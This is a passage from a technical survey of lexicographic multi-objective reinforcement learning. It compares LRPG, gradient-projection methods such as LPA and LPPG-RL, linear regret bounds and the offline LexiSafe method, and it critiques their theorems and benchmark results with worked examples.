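The proof uses the same faulty step about sums of invex objectives as the 2022 theorem. Treating the sum as a single reward does not repair the step here, because K_2 is not a return. K_2 compares the policy's behaviour across states, which a reward for a single state and action cannot express. The team's argument for K_2 covers policies stored as a table, not neural networks.

Even if the theorem holds, the slack limits only the reward lost when there is no noise. With a slack of 0.005, the robot takes the detour in the open on half of its runs. If the penalty for lava were 1,000 instead of 10, the same policy would still satisfy the constraint, but its regret would be about 25 instead of 0.28.

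### Results under noise

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested LRPG in three small grid worlds from the MiniGrid suite. In LavaGap and LavaCrossing the agent must get past lava, and in DynamicObstacles it must avoid moving objects. They compared its PPO version, LR-PPO, with ordinary PPO and with SA-PPO, a 2020 method that trains against worst-case disturbances. Each score comes from the median of ten agents over 50 runs. The LR-PPO agents in this table trained with uniform noise.

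| Task | Noise | PPO | LR-PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | Uniform | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| | Adversarial | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing | None | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| | Uniform | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| | Adversarial | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| DynamicObstacles | None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | Uniform | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| | Adversarial | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

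In LavaCrossing, LR-PPO lost 0.02 of reward without noise and gained 0.42 with it. The uniform test used the same noise as training, which favours LR-PPO. Agents trained with Gaussian noise still scored 0.89 on this test, so the benefit does not require training and test noise to match exactly. SA-PPO did better in all three tasks when an adversary chose the errors.

The A2C version gained less. Under uniform noise in LavaCrossing it scored 0.78, compared with 0.66 for ordinary A2C, and under adversarial noise both scored close to zero. A variant replaces K_2 with a penalty on the value lost by acting on a wrong observation, which lets the policy act differently in two states when confusing them does no harm. This variant scored 0.56 in DynamicObstacles under uniform noise, compared with 0.43 for the A2C version, but it has no convergence proof.

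How much the slack contributed is unclear because the tolerance stated in the paper cannot be the intended one. The paper sets ε = 0.99k_1 "to deviate as little as possible from the primary objective", but under the constraint K_1 ≥ k_1 − ε, this value would let the agent lose 99% of its reward. The intended rule is presumably K_1 ≥ 0.99k_1, a slack of 1%. The expression ε = 0.99k_1 appears in both the preprint, *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022), and the published version.

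The scores are not enough to determine which slack the code used. The preprint gives fixed weights of 2 for reward and 1 for robustness, and the robustness objective starts only after a third of training. With a slack of 99%, the multiplier would almost never rise above zero, so LRPG would amount to a fixed weighted sum, 2K_1 + K_2, which could also have kept most of the reward. Whichever slack was used, the fixed weights violate the theorem's timescale conditions. Comparing slacks of 1%, 5% and 99% with everything else unchanged would show whether the constraint had any effect.

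## Replacing multipliers with gradient projection, 2024 and 2025

Gradient projection avoids the slowly updated multipliers and the long list of ordered step sizes that PB-LRL needs. At each update, the algorithm takes the gradient of a lower-priority objective, removes the part that would harm a higher-priority one, and moves the policy along what remains. Tercan and Prabhu built such a method for objectives with thresholds in 2024, and Qiu and colleagues built one for strict priority in 2025.

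### One projection by hand

Let g_i be the gradient of J_i with respect to the policy's parameters. A small step of size α in direction d changes J_i by about α(g_i · d), where the dot product g_i · d is positive if the vectors are less than 90° apart. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to describe the conflict near a safety limit, where a step that raises reward also raises cost if their gradients have a positive dot product.

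Take a policy with two parameters, g_1 = (1, 2) for safety and g_2 = (2, −6) for reward. Their dot product is −10, so a step along g_2 lowers safety. Adding a multiple of g_1 removes the harm:

d = g_2 + λg_1, with λ = max(0, −g_1 · g_2 / |g_1|²)

Here |g_1|² is 5, so λ is 2 and d is (4, −2). The dot product of d with g_1 is 0, and its dot product with g_2 is 20, compared with 40 for g_2 with itself. To a first approximation, the update leaves safety unchanged and improves reward half as much as following g_2 would. The directions x with g_1 · x ≥ 0 form a half-space, and d is the one nearest to g_2.

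The weight λ is still a Lagrange multiplier, but the algorithm calculates it from the current gradients instead of learning it. In the two-action task, with p as the parameter, the slopes are −0.1 and 1, so λ is 10 at the first update. In the earlier PB-LRL run with constant step sizes, the relative weight on safety took 771 updates to reach 10.

The projected direction in that task is 1 − 10 · 0.1 = 0, so the policy doesn't move. Any change that increases reward reduces safety, and projection alone would leave p wherever it started, even at 0.9. A lexicographic method therefore also needs a rule for improving the higher objective, and it must project only the lower objective's gradient. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the conflicting part from both gradients, which gives neither priority.

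### Earlier projection methods

Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya were using projection in reinforcement learning by 2008. Their paper from that year, *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, combined a constrained policy gradient with evolution on small robots called Cyber Rodents. Tercan and Prabhu credit it with the half-space projection. Their 2009 book chapter, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, sets out the gradient method in detail. The agent maximises one average reward while the others must reach fixed thresholds. When constraints are at their limit, the algorithm projects the main gradient onto the directions that leave those constraints unchanged. A separate restoration move corrects any violation.

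On a task with three states and three constraints, the projection method met the constraints early in training and then found the best policy. A simpler method, which followed the gradient of a violated constraint if there was one and the gradient of the main reward otherwise, took longer to meet the constraints and never maximised the main reward. Another simpler method, which trained on the plain sum of all the rewards, earned the most main reward by breaking one constraint.

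If the projected gradient is zero, the algorithm may drop a constraint and try again. It uses the multipliers to choose which one, so it could drop the constraint that matters most to the designer. Tercan and Prabhu consider this unacceptable when the objectives are ranked.

Gong, Liu and Liu (2021), in *Automatic and Harmless Regularization with Constrained and Lexicographic Optimization*, developed a projection method for two ranked objectives. The full text also circulates as *Bi-objective Trade-off with Dynamic Barrier Gradient Descent*. Their method picks the direction nearest to g_2 that satisfies g_1 · d ≥ b, where the "dynamic barrier" b sets how fast the first objective must rise or may fall. This changes the weight to

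λ = max(0, (b − g_1 · g_2) / |g_1|²).

For lexicographic problems, they use b = |g_1|², possibly times a constant, so the first objective has to keep rising until its gradient is zero. In the example above, b is 5, λ is 3 and d is (5, 0), which improves both objectives.

If J_1 has a fixed limit c instead, b can be c − J_1. When safety is below the limit, b is positive, which forces safety up. Above the limit, b is negative, so safety may fall, but more slowly as it nears the limit. In the two-action task with c = 0.98, the constraint becomes d ≤ 0.2 − p. The policy therefore approaches p = 0.2 from either side and stays there, whereas learned multipliers made it swing between 0 and 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, p goes from 0 to 0.199 in 50 updates. Like a slack constraint, this choice of b needs an accurate estimate of safety.

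Gong and colleagues also argue that multiplier methods are unsound for non-convex problems because the correct solution can be an unstable point of the methods' updates. In the earlier room task with two discount factors, for example, gradient ascent on the Lagrangian moves away from the best policy for a slack of 0.5, while the barrier brings the agent to that policy from either side.

The convergence results assume exact gradients, a single constraint and infinitely small steps. In the lexicographic case with the barrier above, the smallest squared gradient norm of the main objective up to time t shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, and the smallest squared update norm at least as fast as 1/√t. These results show that the method finds points where progress stops, which need not be optimal. In experiments with two image classifiers on two datasets, the method came within 0.1 percentage points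 of the result from the best fixed weight tested, without tuning. Policy gradients are usually much noisier than the gradients in such tasks.

### The Lexicographic Projection Algorithm

Tercan and Prabhu extended projection to any number of ranked objectives with thresholds. Their Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA) repeats four steps:

1. Find the first objective that is below its threshold. If there is none, choose the last objective, which has no threshold.
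2. Compute its gradient.
3. Project this gradient in turn for each higher objective with which it conflicts.
4. Move along the result if it is compatible with all of these objectives, and otherwise stop.

Their projection is stricter than the half-space version because a step in a direction with zero slope can still lower the objective. For example, J_1 = −(x² + y²) has gradient (−2, 0) at the point (1, 0). The direction (0, 1) has zero slope there, but a step of length α along it changes J_1 from −1 to −1 − α². If an objective is strictly concave, every zero-slope step lowers it, however short the step is. Twenty steps of 0.1, each at right angles to the current gradient, lower J_1 by a total of 0.2, while 200 such steps of 0.01 cover the same distance and lower it by 0.02.

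LPA therefore requires the direction to lie in a cone around g_1, at an angle of at most 90° − Δ. A Δ of zero gives the half-space. If φ is the angle between g_1 and g_2, and g_2 lies outside the cone, the nearest direction inside it is

d = (cos Δ / sin φ) · sin(Δ + φ) · [ g_2 + g_1 (|g_2|/|g_1|)(sin φ tan Δ − cos φ) ].

In the two-parameter example φ is 135°. The table gives the initial rate of change of each objective for the methods so far.

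| Direction | d | Change in J_1 | Change in J_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprojected gradient, g_2 | (2, −6) | −10 | 40 |
| Half-space | (4, −2) | 0 | 20 |
| Cone, Δ = 10° | (3.5, −1.0) | 1.4 | 13.2 |
| Dynamic barrier, b = \|g_1\|² | (5, 0) | 5 | 10 |

Using the cone instead of the half-space reduces progress on reward by about a third and leaves a small safety margin for a finite step. It also makes training stop earlier. The length of d is |g_2| sin(Δ + φ), so with Δ = 10° no usable direction remains once the gradients are 170° apart.

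Proposition 5.1 in the paper states what the margin achieves. Assume that every objective is concave and that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. With small enough steps, LPA then never lowers an objective that has already reached its threshold. It strictly raises the one it is working on, until that objective is at its maximum or no direction fits inside all the cones. For two objectives, the step size that protects the first is

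α ≤ 2 sin Δ · |g_1| / (L sin(Δ + φ) |g_2|).

In the example at (1, 0), a Δ of 10° makes any step of length up to 0.35 safe, while a Δ of 0 reduces the permitted step to zero. The limit also shrinks to zero as g_1 does, so LPA works best with thresholds some way below the attainable maximum.

Returns are generally not concave in a policy's parameters. In the two-action task with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), for example, J_2 is convex for negative θ. But the part of the proof showing that satisfied objectives are protected uses only the bound on how fast gradients change, so it holds without concavity. Concavity is needed to show that ascent on a lower-priority objective reaches its threshold instead of stopping at a poor stationary point. The whole proof assumes exact gradients, and Tercan and Prabhu expect the algorithm to be sensitive to gradient noise.

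Plain LPA can also fail to use the safety loss that a threshold permits. In the two-action task with a threshold of 0.98, an agent that starts at p = 0 already meets the threshold. No direction improves reward without harming safety, so training ends with zero reward. An optional rule solves this by ignoring a higher-priority objective while it is above its threshold by a chosen margin. With a margin of zero, p rises until safety falls to 0.98, and p then stays within about one step of 0.2. A designer who wants slack instead of a threshold could train on safety first and set the threshold to the recorded safety value minus the slack.

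Tercan and Prabhu tested LPA with and without the optional rule on a problem with two variables. The first objective, F_1 = −4x² − y² + xy, had to reach at least −0.5, and the second was to maximize F_2 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 0.5)². Plain LPA ended with F_2 at −0.580, and the optional rule improved this to −0.554. Both are well below the best value the threshold allows, about −0.438, near x = 0.35 and y = 0.39.

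### LPA in mazes and a fruit tree

The reinforcement learning version of LPA adds the projection to REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm without a critic. Tercan and Prabhu chose mazes where methods that filter individual actions fail. In one, the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. With a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, a detour around a bad tile lowers an action's value from 0.9 to 0.729, so the filter must use a slack of at least 0.171 to allow it. Next to the goal, walking into a wall instead of entering lowers the value by only 0.1, so the same slack allows the agent to do that forever. A uniform slack can allow the detour and rule out walking into the wall only if γ is below about 0.62.

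LPA, a policy gradient method, has no such filter. In this maze, 4 of 10 random seeds produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 test episodes. In another maze, where avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 did. LPA can therefore sometimes solve tasks that methods with the filter cannot.

Fruit Tree Navigation has more objectives. The agent descends a five-level binary tree to a fruit with six nutrient values, and has to find the fruit that fits the user's thresholds. Over three seeds, neither the value-based method nor the half-space projection found it reliably. LPA succeeded with a suitable Δ, but the result was sensitive to that choice. The designer therefore has to tune Δ instead of the multipliers' learning rates.

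### LPPG-RL: the nearest permitted direction

Qiu and colleagues wanted a method without thresholds or cone angles. Their algorithm, described in *LPPG-RL*, stands for lexicographically projected policy gradient reinforcement learning. At each update it draws a number N at random between 1 and the number of objectives, M, and solves

minimise |d − g_N|² subject to g_i · d ≥ −ε_i for every i ≤ N.

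The solution is the direction closest to objective N's gradient that does not lower any of the top N objectives by more than a tolerance ε_i, which is zero by default. If the only solution is zero, the algorithm reduces N by one and tries again.

Choosing N at random, which the paper calls subproblem exploration, provides the missing rule for improving higher objectives. If N were always M, the direction would often lie on the boundary of a constraint, where the higher objective does not improve. With random N, each objective's own gradient is the target in some updates. In the two-action task, drawing N = 2 gives no usable direction, so the algorithm falls back to N = 1 and p drops to 0, the correct strict solution.

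With several constraints, projecting onto one half-space after another can give the wrong answer. Let g_1 = (1, 0), g_2 = (1, 1) and g_3 = (−2, −1). Projecting g_3 onto the first objective's half-space gives (0, −1), and projecting that onto the second's gives (0.5, −0.5). This direction satisfies both constraints, but its dot product with g_3 is −0.5, so it lowers the third objective. No direction improves the third objective without harming one of the others, so the permitted direction nearest to g_3 is zero.

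Dykstra's projection algorithm, a method from the 1980s, corrects this by remembering what each projection changed. Before it projects onto a half-space again, it undoes the change it made there last time. In this example, successive rounds end at (0.5, −0.5), (0.25, −0.25) and (0.125, −0.125), and so on towards zero. (The update formula in the paper's main text leaves out part of the correction, but the listing in its appendix has the standard form.)

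Qiu and colleagues timed this step against three general-purpose solvers, all of which found the same directions to within a relative error of one in a million.

| Goals in the task | Dykstra (ms) | Fastest general solver (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 18.30 |
| 10 | 5.33 | 41.46 |
| 20 | 22.15 | 87.37 |
| 50 | 686 | 702 |
| 100 | 2,983 | 2,908 |

Dykstra's algorithm is about 20 times as fast with one goal (three objectives in total), but the advantage almost disappears at 50 goals, though few designers would rank that many objectives.

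### Tolerance per update adds up

Unlike slack, the tolerance ε_i limits the loss in each update rather than over the whole of training. An update with step size α may lower objective i by up to αε_i, and the next update starts from the lower value. With a step size of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.01, each update may lower the objective by up to 0.00001, so 100,000 updates may lower it by up to 1. In the two-action task, where safety can fall by only 0.1 in total, 10,000 such updates could take the agent from always careful to always quick.

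The random choice of N works against this, because some updates raise safety again. In the two-action task, the direction is −0.1 when N = 1 and, for ε below 0.1, 10ε when N = 2. The two values of N are equally likely, so on average p falls if ε is below 0.01 and rises if it is above. A tolerance of 0.009 therefore leads to p = 0 and one of 0.011 to p = 1, while at exactly 0.01 the policy wanders at random. The tolerance behaves like a fixed weight, and no value holds p at 0.2.

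Slack on the whole return avoids this by measuring the loss from a fixed reference value. The dynamic barrier could protect LPPG-RL in the same way if k_i − τ − J_i replaced each −ε_i, because the permitted decline would then shrink as the slack was used up. Qiu and colleagues set all tolerances to zero in their experiments, so the problem did not arise.

### The step size that the theorem allows

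Theorem 1 in *LPPG-RL* states that the actor and critic converge to a local or global lexicographic optimum. It assumes smooth objectives and a critic that learns on a faster timescale than the actor, with the usual conditions on the step sizes. It also requires

α ≤ min_i 2(g_i · d) / (L_i |d|²),

where L_i limits the curvature of objective i. Below this step size, no objective in the subproblem gets worse.

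But the permitted step is zero whenever a constraint is exactly active, which happens at every update where the projection changes the gradient. If g_N harms a higher objective, the nearest permitted direction lies on the boundary, where g_i · d = 0. In the first example, d = (4, −2) has a dot product of zero with g_1, so the permitted step is zero. A positive tolerance makes the problem worse because g_i · d can then be negative. The condition also conflicts with the requirement that the step sizes sum to infinity. LPA's cone avoids the problem by keeping the dot product positive.

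The claim that higher objectives never get worse could be replaced by a weaker guarantee that their total loss is finite. With zero tolerance and exact gradients, one update can lower objective i by at most L_i α²|d|²/2. Because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the total loss is finite if the directions are bounded. For example, with L_i = 2, directions no longer than 1 and steps of 0.01/t^0.6, the loss over an endless run is at most about 0.0006.

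Convergence to a lexicographic optimum needs a further argument. The proof relies on a lemma about actor-critics that follow the gradient of one fixed objective, but LPPG-RL follows a direction that depends on the random N and on which constraints are active. This direction is generally not the gradient of any single function.

Theorem 2 bounds the change in each return from one update:

J_i(π′) − J_i(π) ≥ α(g_i · d)/(1 − γ) − (2γC_i/(1 − γ)²) √(η/2)

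Here η limits the divergence between the old and new policies, and C_i is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. When the constraint is active, the first term is zero, so the bound permits a loss. With γ = 0.99, C_i = 0.001 and η = 0.000001, the loss can be as large as 0.014 per update. The derivation also drops second-order terms, which are the ones that matter when the slope is zero.

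### The navigation comparison

Qiu and colleagues compared LPPG-PPO, the PPO version of their algorithm, with LPPO and LPA on a map they designed. The agent starts near one corner and must reach a goal behind an obstacle. Staying on the map has the highest priority and earns 1 per step for up to 100 steps. Avoiding the obstacle comes second and reaching the goal third. Two further tasks add a second goal as a fourth objective and differ in which goal ranks higher. The table gives the average returns and standard deviations over ten seeds after one million steps.

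| Task | Method | On the map | Obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | LPA | 100 ± 0 | −19 ± 1 | 714 ± 52 | – |
| | LPPO | 100 ± 0 | −20 ± 1 | 740 ± 13 | – |
| | LPPG-PPO without random N | 100 ± 0 | −12 ± 17 | 704 ± 164 | – |
| | LPPG-PPO | 98 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 | 427 ± 58 | – |
| Two goals | LPA | 98 ± 4 | 0 ± 0 | 631 ± 66 | 246 ± 604 |
| | LPPO | 100 ± 1 | −10 ± 8 | 753 ± 62 | 382 ± 612 |
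| | LPPG-PPO without random N | 98 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 | 199 ± 391 | 604 ± 13 |
| | LPPG-PPO | 96 ± 4 | 0 ± 1 | 587 ± 93 | 459 ± 71 |
| Two goals, ranks swapped | LPA | 97 ± 10 | 0 ± 0 | 603 ± 48 | −39 ± 11 |
| | LPPO | 100 ± 0 | −10 ± 7 | 785 ± 30 | 197 ± 231 |
| | LPPG-PPO without random N | 98 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 | 258 ± 375 | 612 ± 22 |
| | LPPG-PPO | 97 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 | 591 ± 42 | 426 ± 38 |

By the paper's criteria, only LPPG-PPO completed every objective in all three tasks. LPPO failed to avoid the obstacle in each of them. LPA failed to avoid the obstacle in the first task and missed the second goal in the other two.

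Strict lexicographic order would rank the methods differently. LPPO has the highest return for staying on the map, or ties for it, in every task, so it would beat LPPG-PPO before the obstacle objective was considered. An agent that left the map halfway through 4% of its runs would average 98 steps. Qiu and colleagues attribute this shortfall to exploration noise and treat the objective as complete. In both two-goal tasks, LPA's averages are also at least as high as LPPG-PPO's on the first three objectives. The gaps are small compared with the spread between seeds, and most designers would accept them for a much better fourth objective, which is a form of slack that the algorithm itself doesn't have.

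The paper also tests LPPG-PPO on a simulated humanoid that should stay upright first, move forward second and save energy third. Ordinary PPO with default weights scored higher for staying upright (571 against 543), but LPPG-PPO did better on forward movement (108 against 62) and energy use (16 against 27). Each step upright earns 5 points, so both agents fell over after about 110 steps. The test shows that the projection runs on a larger control problem, but it doesn't include LPPO or LPA, and neither agent learned to stay upright for long.

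### Why LPPO failed

Qiu and colleagues attribute LPPO's failure to its sensitivity to how the multipliers are set. The one-goal results make this plausible. LPPO's agents earned about 313 more reward for the goal than LPPG-PPO's and lost 20 at the obstacle, so the relative weight on the obstacle would have to exceed about 16 before a detour became worthwhile. A multiplier that is updated slowly might not reach that weight within a million steps.

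The paper's training curves suggest another possible cause. The obstacle penalty reached zero early, and the goal then became the main target. When the agent later learned to drive through the obstacle, LPPO's multiplier should have risen. But if the convergence test had not yet set the reference value, or set it while the agent was crossing the obstacle, little would have pushed the multiplier up. That would be a fault in how the implementation sets the reference value, and a better learning rate would not correct it.

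Without random N, the agent trained with projection still hit the obstacle in the one-goal task and favoured the lower-ranked goal in the two-goal tasks. Much of LPPG-PPO's success therefore comes from how it divides training among the objectives. LPPO could use the same schedule by ascending the Lagrangian of a randomly chosen level at each update, but the study did not test this.

All three tasks use the same map, which the new method's designers chose. In the driving study by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, LPPO did learn continuous control, though it trained for 45 times as many steps. To test whether the multipliers are the cause, one could rerun the navigation tasks with several multiplier learning rates, a reference value averaged over many batches, and the random schedule switched on and off for both methods.

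## Guarantees for finite data

The agents in the navigation comparison trained for one million steps, but no convergence theorem for PB-LRL or LPPG-RL gives reason to think this is enough. A limit theorem can hold whether an algorithm needs a thousand steps or 10^20, and it does not limit how much safety the agent gives up before it converges. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) describes finite-time guarantees as the remedy, because they relate the number of samples or updates to the accuracy achieved. For ranked objectives, such guarantees exist mainly for agents that are simpler than LA2C and LPPO or that learn from recorded data.

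### Regret and sample complexity

Let Δ_t be the amount by which the agent's policy in round t falls short of the best return. Regret is the sum of Δ_t over all rounds so far. Sample complexity is the number of rounds in which Δ_t exceeds a chosen accuracy ε or, when the agent learns first and acts later, the number of samples it needs to produce a policy within ε of the best. (In this section ε is an accuracy, not a slack.)

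*EUBRL* (2025) points out that low regret does not imply few bad rounds, or the reverse. Suppose one agent loses 1 in each of its first 100 rounds and nothing afterwards, while another loses 0.01 in every round forever. With ε = 0.02, the first agent has 100 bad rounds and the second has none, but after a million rounds the first has a regret of 100 and the second a regret of 10,000. For a robot that learns among people, regret on the safety objective measures the harm done during training.

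The theory for a single reward is well developed. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) determines, up to a constant factor, how many samples the hardest discounted problems require if the agent can sample any action in any state. The paper describes this setting as highly idealised.

With ranked objectives, regret must be measured separately for each objective. Hüyük and Tekin (2019) defined such a measure for one-step problems in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*. If the agent knows the best expected rewards in advance, its expected regret stays below a fixed bound. Otherwise, its regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Xue et al. later obtained a regret bound of about d√n after n rounds in *Multiple Trade-Offs*, where d is the number of features that describe an option. An earlier bound was about n^(2/3), but it used a different, priority-based definition of regret.

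### A regret bound for linear problems

Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, extended these results to tasks with many steps. The agent runs n episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. Its regret on objective i is

R_i = Σ_k ( J_i(π*) − J_i(π_k) ),

where π_k is the policy in episode k and π* is the strict lexicographic optimum. A lower objective can have negative regret. In the two-action task, an agent that always takes the quick action has R_1 = 0.1n and R_2 = −n, so a low R_2 is good news only if R_1 is low too.

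The agent knows d features of every state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features, with unknown weights. Every finite task fits this description if each state-action pair has its own feature, but d is then the number of pairs.

The algorithm estimates the value of each action for each objective and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. If an action's estimates are too uncertain, the agent tries that action. Otherwise it filters the actions objective by objective, halves the permitted uncertainty and repeats. The agent cannot choose the action with the highest estimate for every objective, because the lexicographic optimum may not maximize the later ones. If two actions have values (2, 3) and (1, 4), the optimum is the first action, which gets 3 on the second objective although 4 is available. The usual equation for optimal values therefore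 fails for objectives after the first.

Filtering can also fail by removing the optimal action, as Xue and colleagues illustrate with three actions worth (5, 5, 5), (1, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 1), the first of which is the lexicographic optimum. If the estimates are rough, the filter for the first objective removes the second action but keeps the third, since 4 is close to 5. The filter for the second objective then removes the first action, because 5 is far below 10. This leaves the agent with the third action, which has the worst value on the third objective.

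The algorithm avoids this with a wider tolerance for lower objectives. If u is the current uncertainty, the tolerance for objective i is

(2 + 4λ + … + 4λ^(i−1)) u.

The constant λ bounds how much a lower-priority objective can gain per unit lost on a higher-priority one. In the example, the third action gains 5 for a loss of 1, so λ is 5. With u = 0.5, the tolerances for the first two objectives are 1 and 11, and both actions remain. When u falls below 0.5, the first filter removes the third action. These tolerances resemble the adaptive tolerance that Skalse and colleagues considered for their value-based agent.

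With high probability, the regret on objective i is then at most of the order

Λ_i · dH²√n, with Λ_i = 1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1),

up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√n. For the first objective Λ_1 is 1, and the bound matches near-optimal single-reward results in its dependence on d and n.

### What the bound assumes

In the two-action task, λ is 10, the same as the Lagrange multiplier, so Λ_2 is 11. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average safety loss falls to 0.01 after 40,000 episodes, and the bound on average reward loss falls to 0.01 after 4.8 million. If the quick action had a safety of 0.999999, λ would be a million, and the reward bound would take about 4 × 10^16 episodes to reach 0.01. Near-ties on a high-priority objective take many episodes to resolve, and the agent must resolve them to determine which action ranks first under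 the strict order.

The algorithm takes λ as an input, so the designer again has to specify the exchange rate between objectives. If λ is too small, the filter may discard the best action. Xue and colleagues leave open whether a comparable bound is possible without this assumption.

A second part of the assumption, which may be more restrictive, requires the lexicographically best action to remain best when other values from a certain family replace the true future value. The proof needs this because it uses the agent's changing estimates. The paper does not specify which members of the family this covers. If they include a future value of zero, the best action must be best on immediate reward alone, which excludes tasks where the agent gives up reward now to gain more later.

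The bound is also very loose for ordinary tasks. In a grid with 100 squares, four actions and 100 steps per episode, d is 400 and dH² is four million. No policy can lose more than 100 per episode, so even for the first objective the bound is uninformative until about 1.6 billion episodes.

None of this carries over to LA2C or LPPO. A neural network learns its own features, so the agent has no fixed linear model from which to compute its uncertainty. If the true task is only approximately linear, with error ε, the regret bound gains a term Λ_i · εdH²n. In the grid, an error of 0.001 adds 4,000 per episode, which is again more than any policy can lose. A policy gradient explores only through its own randomness and shifts probabilities gradually, whereas the linear algorithm directs exploration toward uncertain actions and eliminates others. The benchmark π* is deterministic and has no slack,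 so the result does not help a designer who wants p = 0.2.

### LexiSafe: learning from recorded data

An agent that learns entirely from recorded data does no harm during training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, combine this approach with ranked objectives. Their single-cost version trains one policy network in two phases:

1. In the safety phase, the policy imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that have a lower estimated cost than is usual in that state.
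2. In the reward phase, the same network continues to learn, now with more weight on actions that earn a high reward. A Lagrange multiplier λ is meant to keep the cost below a limit κ.

The second phase weights each action by exp(βA_r − λA_c), where A_r and A_c are the action's advantages in reward and cost, and β controls how strongly the policy favours good actions. Some of the printed formulas for this phase have the wrong sign. The value estimates come from implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only actions found in the data. The phases can alternate at every update or run one after the other.

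Because the limit κ is a threshold rather than a slack, the reward phase solves an ordinary constrained MDP, and the safety phase only provides its starting point.

### The bounds and the coverage assumption

Let N be the number of recorded samples, T = 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, w the number of weights in the network and L its number of layers. Up to constants and logarithms, Theorems 1 and 2 state that, with high probability,

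cost of the safety-phase policy ≤ κ + c T² √(C w L / N),

best reward within the limit − reward of the final policy ≤ r T² √(C w L / N).

Here c and r are the largest cost and reward per step, and C measures how well the data cover the policies in question (it may differ between the phases). Setting both error terms to ε and solving for N gives Theorem 3, a sample count of order

(T⁴/ε²) · C w L · max(c², r²).

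Halving ε multiplies the required number of samples by 4, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 16. With γ = 0.99, costs and rewards of at most 1, perfect coverage, and 20,000 weights in three layers, an accuracy of 1 out of a possible 100 takes about 6 × 10^12 samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose for deep networks. With several ranked costs, the safety part of the sample count grows linearly with the number of phases.

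The coverage constant C is the largest ratio of how often a considered policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Suppose the quick action makes up 1% of the data for the two-action task. A policy with p = 0.2 takes it 20 times as often, which gives C = 20, and a policy that always takes it gives C = 100. If the data never contain the quick action, no finite C exists. Records from a careful operator may therefore cover the faster policies poorly.

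Both proofs also have gaps. One step relies on coverage to control the largest error in the value estimates, but coverage controls only an average error. If the estimates are wrong by 1 on an action that makes up 1% of the data, and exact elsewhere, their root-mean-square error is 0.1 but their largest error is still 1. Another step splits an action's true advantage into an estimated advantage and estimation errors, then drops the estimated advantage. With perfect estimates the remaining terms would be zero, so the proof would imply that every policy is optimal. This is false in the two-action task, where the quick action has a cost 0.1 higher than the careful one however accurate the estimates are. A repair would have to use the fact, absent from the printed proof, that training favours actions with low estimated cost.

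### Is the final policy safe?

Even with both proofs repaired, the theorems would not bound the deployed policy's cost. Theorem 1 bounds the cost of the policy after the safety phase, and Theorem 2 concerns the reward of the policy after the reward phase.

In the two-action task, let the cost be 0.1p and κ be 0.02. Suppose the safety phase ends at p = 0 and the reward phase at p = 1. The safety-phase policy has no cost, so Theorem 1 holds. The best reward within the limit is 0.2 and the final policy earns 1, so Theorem 2 also holds. Yet the final policy has a cost of 0.1, five times the limit. Theorem 3 describes the final policy as safe and optimal, but its proof only combines the two earlier bounds. In describing the method, Yang and colleagues assume that the network has preserved its safety and say that this should hold empirically.

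The multiplier is supposed to prevent such an outcome, but it needs to know the current policy's cost. For the single-cost version, the paper suggests estimating it from a random batch of the recorded data, which gives the cost of whoever collected the data. If the quick action makes up 10% of the records, the recorded cost is 0.01. This is below the limit, so a multiplier that starts at zero stays there. A reward phase that runs to convergence on its own then leads to

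p = 0.1e^β / (0.1e^β + 0.9).

With β = 1, p is 0.23 and the cost is 0.023, slightly over the limit. With β = 5, the highest value tested in the paper, p is 0.94 and the cost is 0.094. If half of the records contain the quick action, the recorded cost is 0.05 and the multiplier rises forever, even when the policy has become completely careful. An estimate of the current policy's own cost would correct both faults, but it is hard to obtain from recorded data.

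### Benchmark scores

The experiments provide better evidence of safety than the theorems do. Yang and colleagues used DSRL, a collection of recorded data for safe reinforcement learning, and trained five agents per task. They scaled each cost so that 1 is the limit. The table gives averages over five tasks from Safety Gymnasium and seven from Bullet Safety Gym. (The averages printed for the cost of BC-Safe do not match the paper's individual results, so the table uses recalculated ones.)

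| Method | Reward, Safety Gymnasium | Cost | Reward, Bullet | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 9 of 12 |
| COptiDICE | 0.51 | 2.62 | 0.53 | 2.32 | 4 of 12 |
| CPQ | −0.08 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 7 of 12 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 12 of 12 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 12 of 12 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 12 of 12 |

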